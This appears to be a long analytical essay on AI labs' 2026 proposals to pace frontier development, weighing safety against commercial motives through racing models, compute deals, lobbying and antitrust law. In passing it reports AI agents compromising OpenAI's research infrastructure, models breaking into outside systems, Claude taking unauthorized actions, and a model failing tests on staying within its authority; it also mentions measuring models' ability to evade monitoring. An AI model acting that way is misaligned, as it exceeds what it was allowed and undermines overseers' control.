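In November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he thought authoritarian states must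 not build powerful AI first. The wait would delay research, but a lab could keep buying chips during it.

OpenAI's proposals that month concerned capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Pachocki had suggested labs set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone.

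A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wanted the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

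Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning.

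凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) details Kaplan's examples of how poorly pretraining scores can reflect overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic rated their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower overall rating, 137 against 149. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that a lab could, at almost no cost, make its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model.

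He also feared that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. A lab would also have a reason to move its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it might save little money. Kaplan proposed that labs also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He said his aim was to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

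### Whether any of them asked for a compute cap

None of these proposals includes a compute growth cap among its main measures, and none of the speakers gives the cost of computing power as a reason to slow down. In 2023, OpenAI suggested limiting compute growth, but its leaders did not return to the idea in their November proposal.

Amodei's phrase about commercial advantage is the closest to the financial argument. If every lab slows down together, none needs to lose customers to the others, which is also how a cap would work in the three-lab example. But he was saying that coordination would let labs be careful without losing business, and he did not say it would make them richer than they are now. Someone who cared only about safety would also want assurance that every lab would slow down, because otherwise the more careful labs would fall behind.

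When developers do mention cost, they usually mean what they lose by slowing down. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman said that a further pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also suffer such losses if it slowed down alone, so they don't show whether the labs would gain by slowing down together.

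In OpenAI's November statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies that wanted relief from competition might still praise it in public, especially with antitrust regulators listening, but Altman and Brockman were hardly asking for relief here.

The choice of what to limit is more informative. A company that wanted to save money would do best with a limit on chip purchases, or at least on the total compute used for research. One that feared powerful AI would have reason to prefer a limit on capability, because better methods can make a model more powerful without extra compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He doubted that perplexity was exactly the right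 measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

The developers proposed limits that suit safety and would save money only indirectly. This is the best evidence in their proposals that financial relief isn't their main goal. It isn't conclusive, because a lab that couldn't build a better model under a capability limit might eventually order fewer chips, and its executives surely know this.

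Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity figures would also give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Accepting that disadvantage makes the disclosure a little more persuasive than a statement of concern, but OpenAI gave up less than it would have by stopping a training run, and Anthropic soon published its own figures in return.

### Compute deals before and after September

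Amodei's September essay did not slow Anthropic's purchases. The commitments in its filings rose 73 per cent between September and November, although some of the increase comes from a broader definition of commitments. Anthropic was probably also negotiating some of the new contracts before Amodei wrote the essay.

These contracts don't show that he was insincere. He asked for limits on how fast models improve, and a lab can respect such limits while it buys chips to serve more customers. Anthropic didn't have enough computing power for its existing customers. Stopping purchases before anyone had agreed to a limit would also have been risky, since rivals might have kept buying and taken those customers.

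The contracts are harder to reconcile with a wish for financial relief. A lab that hoped to save money through a cap would try to keep its commitments short or easy to cancel. Apart from the agreement with xAI, most of Anthropic's commitments are hard to leave, and in the autumn it moved towards longer contracts. It seems to have expected to need the chips whatever rules followed.

Musk's companies benefited from those purchases, so when he wrote "Dario is right", he was agreeing with one of his largest customers. A limit on capability could help him by restraining stronger labs before his own and by leaving Anthropic free to keep renting his chips. A cap on chip purchases would have threatened that rental income.

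Hassabis's support didn't visibly slow Google's spending either. But most of Alphabet's data centres serve purposes other than frontier training, and Hassabis, its chief scientist, doesn't set its budget. His one short post is weak evidence of what the company wanted.

A wish for relief from the spending race is more plausible at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI probably spent more on compute than it earned in 2026. However, Siddiqui reports that in September, when Altman was discussing a pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute. A pause in training might have let OpenAI use some of its chips to serve more subscribers, but that is a reason to use its compute differently rather than to want less of it.

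OpenAI paused some aspects of training on its own for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold. In September OpenAI said that it had resumed some of the work under stronger controls while other parts remained paused. Fear explains this better than a wish for relief from competition, because a lab that stops alone gives its rivals an advantage. However, the company was also under pressure to respond to a public security failure.

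The pauses did not amount to a general slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and announced days later that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It then revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts.

Altman also told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI needs a great deal of money for its data centres, so waiting could have been expensive, but it probably had other ways to raise funds, since private investors valued it at about $1.25 trillion in late November, on Parekh's figures. Demand for its shares had also weakened in the spring, which gave it a commercial reason to wait.

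Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The fear within these companies is clearly real, but it may not determine what the companies ask for.

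### The charge of regulatory capture

Berkowitz reports that on the day of Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, a technology investor who has worked for the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to serve themselves, often by keeping out competitors. Sacks repeated the charge about Amodei's November plan.

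Sacks's test is too strict. A lab that sincerely fears the race may still refuse to slow down alone, because it expects less careful rivals to overtake it. A lab that wants to save money, or wants rules to hold back its competitors, would also refuse, so refusal doesn't show which motive a lab has. If a lab did stop alone for a long time, that would be strong evidence of fear.

Some critics think the rules would mainly hurt small companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claims that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that restrictions on open-source models would hold back firms without billion-dollar budgets. The worry about fixed costs is reasonable. If testing cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

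Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or applied only to the most advanced models. These exemptions address much of the objection about small firms. They help a well-funded developer of open-weight models less, because it could reach the frontier and lose its exemption. It might then struggle to meet safety requirements that depend on monitoring users, since anyone can run its models privately. Closed labs have a commercial interest in such requirements because open-weight models have been taking a growing share of usage on OpenRouter.

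Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was beating OpenAI, reporting profits and preparing to go public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), his own summary of the article, adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine, but argues that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and that outside evaluators will have little effect unless a government can punish the company for what they find.

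The timing fits a wish to protect a lead better than a need for financial relief. If a limit had frozen each lab's position in September, Anthropic would have kept the advantage Karpf describes. Selling shares at the same time is more ambiguous, because a warning that AI could soon take over the internet might frighten investors or persuade them that the company's technology is extraordinarily powerful.

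The details of the proposals are harder to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. A common limit on capability stops the most advanced lab first, while the others can keep improving until they reach it. The proposed wait before using a much stronger model would also apply first to whichever lab had built one. If model scores are a fair measure, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI did not last, since Parekh put the two companies level by the end of November. They might still want to protect their joint lead over everyone else, but expensive testing requirements would do that better than a common limit.

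Amodei explains Anthropic's effort to stay in front as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for a leader, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well, and that a company can set a good example from second place. On Amodei's theory, a frightened company would still try to lead, raise money and buy chips, as would an ambitious company with no fear, so Anthropic's success in the market reveals little about its motives.

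Lobbying is a better test, because a law that binds every lab removes the excuse that rivals would overtake a cautious one. OpenAI's record here is poor. In September Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That opposition makes Altman's support for independent evaluators less convincing, though OpenAI may have preferred a single national rule to many state ones. Altman did keep his promise about evaluators when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in mid-November, but the company had chosen the groups itself and could redact confidential information from their reports.

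In September, labs could also ask the federal government for strict limits without much risk that it would soon impose them. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause." The November proposals were riskier because they came after an election that made AI legislation more likely.

Amodei's position on liability is some of the stronger evidence that he is sincere. In the November essay, he opposed a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter safety rules in most areas. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would more likely ask for protection from state rules and lawsuits.

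## Why one developer rarely holds back alone

A lab's leaders may sincerely want a slower race and still not slow down, because a lab that holds back alone bears the cost while its rivals collect most of the benefit. In the three-lab example, each lab spends 200 competing for a market worth 900 and keeps 100. Suppose one lab cuts its spending to 100. If the other two stay at 200, it keeps 80. But once the first lab retreats, each unit the others spend wins them a larger share, so they spend more. Each of them raises its spending to the amount y at which one more unit only just pays for itself:

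900(100 + y)/(100 + 2y)² = 1.

The solution is about 217. The table shows this case and some others.

| First lab spends | Each rival spends | First lab's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 (no response) | 80 | 160 |
| 100 | 217 | 68 | 149 |
| 180 | 204 | 96 | 108 |
| 300 | 178 | 112 | 66 |

When the first lab halves its spending, total industry spending falls by 66. That lab still loses about a third of its profit, while each rival's profit rises by about half.

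A lab loses much less by making a small cut. If it spends 180 instead of 200, it gives up only about 4, so a lab that wants to be careful, or to look careful, can hold back a little.

The last row shows why labs readily announce large data centres. If a lab can commit to spending 300 before its rivals decide, they cut back to 178 each and its profit rises to 112. Publicly committing to spend less would encourage rivals to spend more.

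The number of labs also affects how much a lab loses by holding back alone. With only two labs, each would spend 225 and keep 225. If one cut its spending to 100, the other would cut to 200, and the first lab would still keep 200.

### Pressures the example leaves out

In the example, a lab that cuts back saves the money at once, but real labs have long contracts. If the restrained lab still owes the full 200, it loses 32 instead of making a profit of 68. It could use the spare half to serve customers, but it would have to earn about 132 that way to be as well off as before. Some of these contracts will outlast many generations of models. The newsletter Live in the Future (2026) describes a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI has leased for 20 years, with guarantees of up to $105 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The first part opens in 2028, and a pause in training would not reduce the rent.

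A lab that delays a release by three months could also lose a lot of business, given how quickly OpenRouter's users switch to newer models. The same quick switching would help it win customers back with a better model, so a short delay probably does little lasting harm.

Investors were already impatient with OpenAI when it announced a slowdown in August 2026. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that shareholders were disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18 per cent from the first quarter to the second. Its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion over the same period, and Anthropic was growing much faster. The journalist Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought the market would probably have reacted strongly if a listed company had taken the same step.

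Anthropic has since provided a partial test. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, it disclosed that it had delayed training its next model. Four days later the shares were still well above the offer price. Other news also affected the share price, but investors evidently did not punish the delay severely.

Employees give a lab reasons both to race and to hold back. Researchers whose training runs are on hold may move to a lab where they can continue, and a lab that falls behind may find it harder to recruit. But many employees signed the July letter on pacing, and some have left because they thought their employer was going too fast, so a lab can also lose people it relies on by racing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including its head of ethics and several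 senior alignment researchers.

Fear of AI can be a reason to keep developing it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences. If powerful AI agents will soon attack computer systems anyway, a lab that stops may leave itself and others with weaker protection. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, since the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is weaker if every lab slows down, because the attackers' models would then improve more slowly too.

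### A shared danger and a prize for arriving early

The spending example also leaves out the danger that worries most supporters of a slowdown. Gan's November 2026 model of three labs shows why a lab may not hold back even if its own work could destroy it.

Each of the three labs in the model chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. The earlier a lab reaches AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with its rivals, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have. Slower development is safer because it gives labs more time to research how to control their models before they reach each new level of capability.

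Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. In the model, labs racing at full speed face a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan then asks how far a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay.

A lab that finishes a month later loses 0.25 per cent of the value of its stake because the money arrives later. It loses another 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize falls, which makes 2.75 per cent in all. Its delay makes only its own models safer, though, and they account for just a third of the danger. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay at all three labs would cut the hazard by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. In symbols, the hurdle is

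Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's inputs this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, which is 8.25.

Under a common rule, all three labs wait, so none loses ground to the others, and the delay reduces the danger from all of them. As a group, they lose only the 0.25 per cent that comes from waiting, so they accept a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by at least that much.

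These percentages are amounts of cumulative hazard, so 8.3 per cent means 0.083. Cutting the hazard by 0.083 from the racing level would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent, while a cut of 0.25 per cent would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So racing labs turn down many delays that all of them would accept under a common rule.

Gan also works out what happens when one lab slows down and the other two respond. All three start with half their compute in capability research.

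| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three slow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the best common level) | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, a lab that holds back alone achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. That reduction is well worth having if the danger is real, but on Gan's formulas the lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred.

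The rivals slow down in this model, whereas in the spending example they speed up. When one lab drops back, each rival's odds of winning improve. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but it also gains more from an extra month's lead, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that with three labs, a small step back by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has anyway. The main case is exactly at that boundary, so rivals would not respond to a very small step.

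The inputs are illustrative, and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the hurdle for a racing lab falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Surveys of AI researchers have put the median estimate of the danger from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. At those levels, the labs in the model would put more than half their compute into research even if there were no prize for arriving early.

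Labs would race less hard if there were fewer of them. With the other inputs unchanged, two labs put 11 per cent of their compute into research, while four put in the maximum of 95 per cent. The race would disappear if every lab published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But a lab that did this alone would help rivals who kept their own findings secret.

### When danger is enough to slow a firm down

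*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about restraint without a rule. It models two firms that can see each other's progress and change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, the level of development researchers know how to control, rises steadily, but a firm can advance faster than it rises. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

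A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by less, with its rival's. If both advance together, both earn more. With α and β for the strength of these two effects and g for the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, the firms do better by racing together than by keeping pace with safety unless the effective rate of disaster is above

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety advances at half its full speed. Both firms then do better by racing unless the effective rate of disaster exceeds 10 per cent a year.

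When the danger is low, the firms race, and no equilibrium has them both hold back permanently. When the danger is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do, much as in the assurance game. When it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable, and the firms can still sustain restraint. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also make restraint easier. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing, because each firm may still expect the other to race.

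In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm sometimes holds back alone. A firm that is behind races, while the leader may pause until safety or its rival catches up. The leader's pause is useful because only the most advanced firm creates danger. In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab adds to the danger, so the other two can still cause a catastrophe after the first slows down. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also race if they are level but already far above the safety threshold, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up.

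Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Frontier labs have stronger models internally than the ones they have released, so a lab that saw no new releases from its rivals would not know whether they had slowed down.

The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. Pachocki argues for building defences with smarter models, which suggests that this assumption may be wrong. If researchers need better AI to make AI safe, a pause would also slow safety progress and so be less useful.

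Neither model includes the money that labs would save by spending less. Faster development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Gan's, compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs choose, and income from serving customers does not affect their decisions. Without any danger, the labs in both models would want to go at full speed even if they could all agree to slow down. The results therefore support a common rule as protection against catastrophe, but not the idea that labs would welcome one to save money.

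### Promises that depended on rivals

Labs' safety policies have come to depend more on what rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

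OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Under its new policy, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if two labs at about the same level both followed such a policy, each could decide that the other was leading, and neither would delay.

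A lab that sets such conditions protects itself from being the only one to stop. The argument that the lab itself would add little danger is less convincing. That would be true if only the most advanced model were dangerous, but models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. A second careless lab therefore seems to add considerable danger, as in Gan's model.

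Proposals for international pauses are often conditional too. One report, as summarised by Fudan University, calls for laboratories in several countries to pause at the same time, with verification. It argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

Even so, OpenAI held back some work that summer without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

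On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that its training runs depended on and restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted some uses of frontier models in its research clusters, where the models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

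OpenAI added a further restriction on 7 August, when early tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself. Work on Astra could continue only in more secure environments. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move there, with safety research due to move first, and the largest planned training run was on hold. Smaller runs, other research and customer products continued.

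OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually good evidence of where the computing power went. In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

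The comparison covers one week and one kind of training, and it starts after the July shutdown had already caused a sharp drop. Still, it shows how quickly researchers found other uses for the chips. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, even though some of the most important training was on hold. A rule that limited only one model or one type of training would probably also lead researchers to use the chips for other work.

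OpenAI slowed some of its research, but the restrictions seem to have saved it little or no money because the rest of the research needed more computing power. Its new monitoring system uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitors, and a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

Rivals did not immediately follow. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued in a risk report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two labs might now release models on different schedules. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). By that reasoning, more labs should work at the frontier, and Meta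 should keep going.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. By the start of September it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). If the pause began soon after the incidents, Anthropic was already holding back some training when it said publicly that it had no need to slow down, and OpenAI was pausing alongside its closest rival without knowing it.

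Both labs stopped after their own models had broken into real systems. Continuing as before would have risked another attack, a worse reputation and stricter regulation, so each lab had reasons to stop that didn't depend on its rivals. The danger was also much more concrete than the future catastrophe in Gan's model, and a lab bears a far larger share of the blame for a break-in by its own model than it would bear of the harm from a disaster that affected everyone.

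Some people doubted that safety was the whole reason. 刘 quotes online commenters who wondered whether labs would start using safety pauses to explain disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. OpenAI's figures partly address this doubt by showing that work on Astra fell suddenly after the new restrictions, but they don't show whether the largest run would otherwise have started on time.

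OpenAI limited the commercial damage from the pause. Altman said that it would affect later models and that new ones would still arrive soon, as GPT-6 Astra did. In late September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release. Huxiu's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026) explains that the model had failed two safety tests, on staying within its authority and on telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI could withhold its best model partly because it had another one to sell. It instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6.1 Astra on the main AI agent tasks at a fifth of the price.

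### Anthropic's delay and its outside evaluators

Anthropic's latest delay is a clearer case of restraint, because no incident forced it. Amodei announced in November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

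*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. That may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay itself, since experienced researchers are scarce.

Even so, the delay is small compared with the restraint in Gan's model, where the lab that slows down gives up almost all its capability research. Anthropic kept its existing models on sale, and it could use the chips for customers or other research while it waited. Its computing power also continued to grow. If spending on compute keeps rising fourfold a year, a developer can spend about 17 per cent more on a training run that starts six weeks later. The larger model that results may make up for part of the delay.

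The delay resembles the small cut in the spending example, which cost a lab only about 4 per cent of its profit. It shows that a lab can choose to slow down a little, even with rivals close behind. But Anthropic had plenty of money and more demand than its chips could serve. A lab with weaker sales might have found a six-week delay harder to accept.

Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators was also one-sided, but it limits secrecy rather than speed. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had the access Amodei had promised. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It can still train a larger model or buy more chips, so it gives up much less to its rivals than it would by slowing down. That probably helps explain why OpenAI was willing to match the promise so quickly.

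Without a limit on speed, more safety work can lead labs to race harder. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent if the same safety effort came with a common rule on speed. Gan doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it covers audits and not speed.

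Evaluators might still make restraint easier later. A lab that trusted their reports would have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly racing ahead, the problem that hidden capabilities cause in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each lab deciding for itself when to slow down. To help with that, evaluators' reports would have to reveal how advanced a lab's unreleased models are, which is the information a lab would most want to keep from its competitors.

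## Why rivals cannot simply agree, and what enforcement would take

Labs that will slow down only if their rivals do could agree to limit spending together, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Suppose the three labs in the earlier example promise one another to spend 100 each. If all of them honor the promise, each keeps 200 a year, twice what it keeps in the race. But if one lab secretly spends 200 while the others spend 100, it takes half the market of 900 and keeps 250, while its rivals keep only 125 each.

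Cheating earns the lab an extra 50, so a fine slightly above 50 would deter it if inspectors always caught it. If they caught one cheat in four, the fine would have to exceed 200, the lab's whole profit under the pact. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 500, more than the 450 that the cheating lab takes in.

A flat fine does not deter a lab that has already broken the limit from overspending further. A fine on each unit of overspending does deter it. The first unit above 100 brings in 2 and costs 1, and later units bring in less, so a fine of 1 per unit makes any amount of cheating unprofitable if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine has to be 4 per unit.

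Labs that made a private pact could not rely on fines, because a court would not enforce an illegal agreement. Their main punishment would be to start racing again, which costs the cheat 100 a year compared with keeping the pact. Leaving interest aside, cheating for T years of a pact that would otherwise last L years pays if

50T > 100(L − T),

or if the lab can hide it for more than two thirds of the time remaining. In a pact with three years to run, rivals have two years to notice. With six months left they have only four months, so a pact with a known end date becomes weaker as that date approaches.

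Cheating is much easier to hide when a lab moves existing chips from serving customers to training than when it adds capacity. A new data centre needs land and a power supply, and a listed company's accounts soon show large purchases, but reassigning chips leaves no such trace.

Going back to racing is also a poor punishment if the lab that cheated has gained a lead its rivals can't close. Gan notes that even when every lab obeys a common rule, a secret advance still improves a lab's odds of winning. A government, unlike rival labs, could bar the cheating lab from selling or using the model it trained illegally. Formula 1's governing body similarly cut Red Bull's testing time in addition to fining it.

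### The antitrust problem

A private pact could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering their supposed benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the ways an agreement helps competition against the ways it harms it.

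An agreement to spend less on improving products is risky under either approach. In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though the carmakers already had the technology to do better.

Saving money would be a particularly bad defence in an antitrust case. Without a pact, competition would force labs to spend that money on better products, and losing that competition is the harm antitrust law tries to prevent. Safety is a more respectable reason but may not be enough. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to low bids and dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was unsafe. A shared testing standard, which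 might make the labs' products better, would be easier to defend than a shared limit on investment.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over the calls for a slowdown. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They rely mainly on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving replies from rival leaders that day, but say the coordination began with the employees' letter in July. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

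The case had produced no reported ruling by early December. The plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to something, and public approval of an essay is weak evidence when nobody named a limit. A signed pact to hold spending at a fixed level would make such a case much easier, since it would prove the agreement and help the plaintiffs estimate customers' losses.

Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing in his essay that the government need not take part in talks between labs but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety. Both positions make sense, because a lab can admit outside evaluators on its own but needs its rivals' agreement to set a common speed. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,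 also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, not just discuss one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill.

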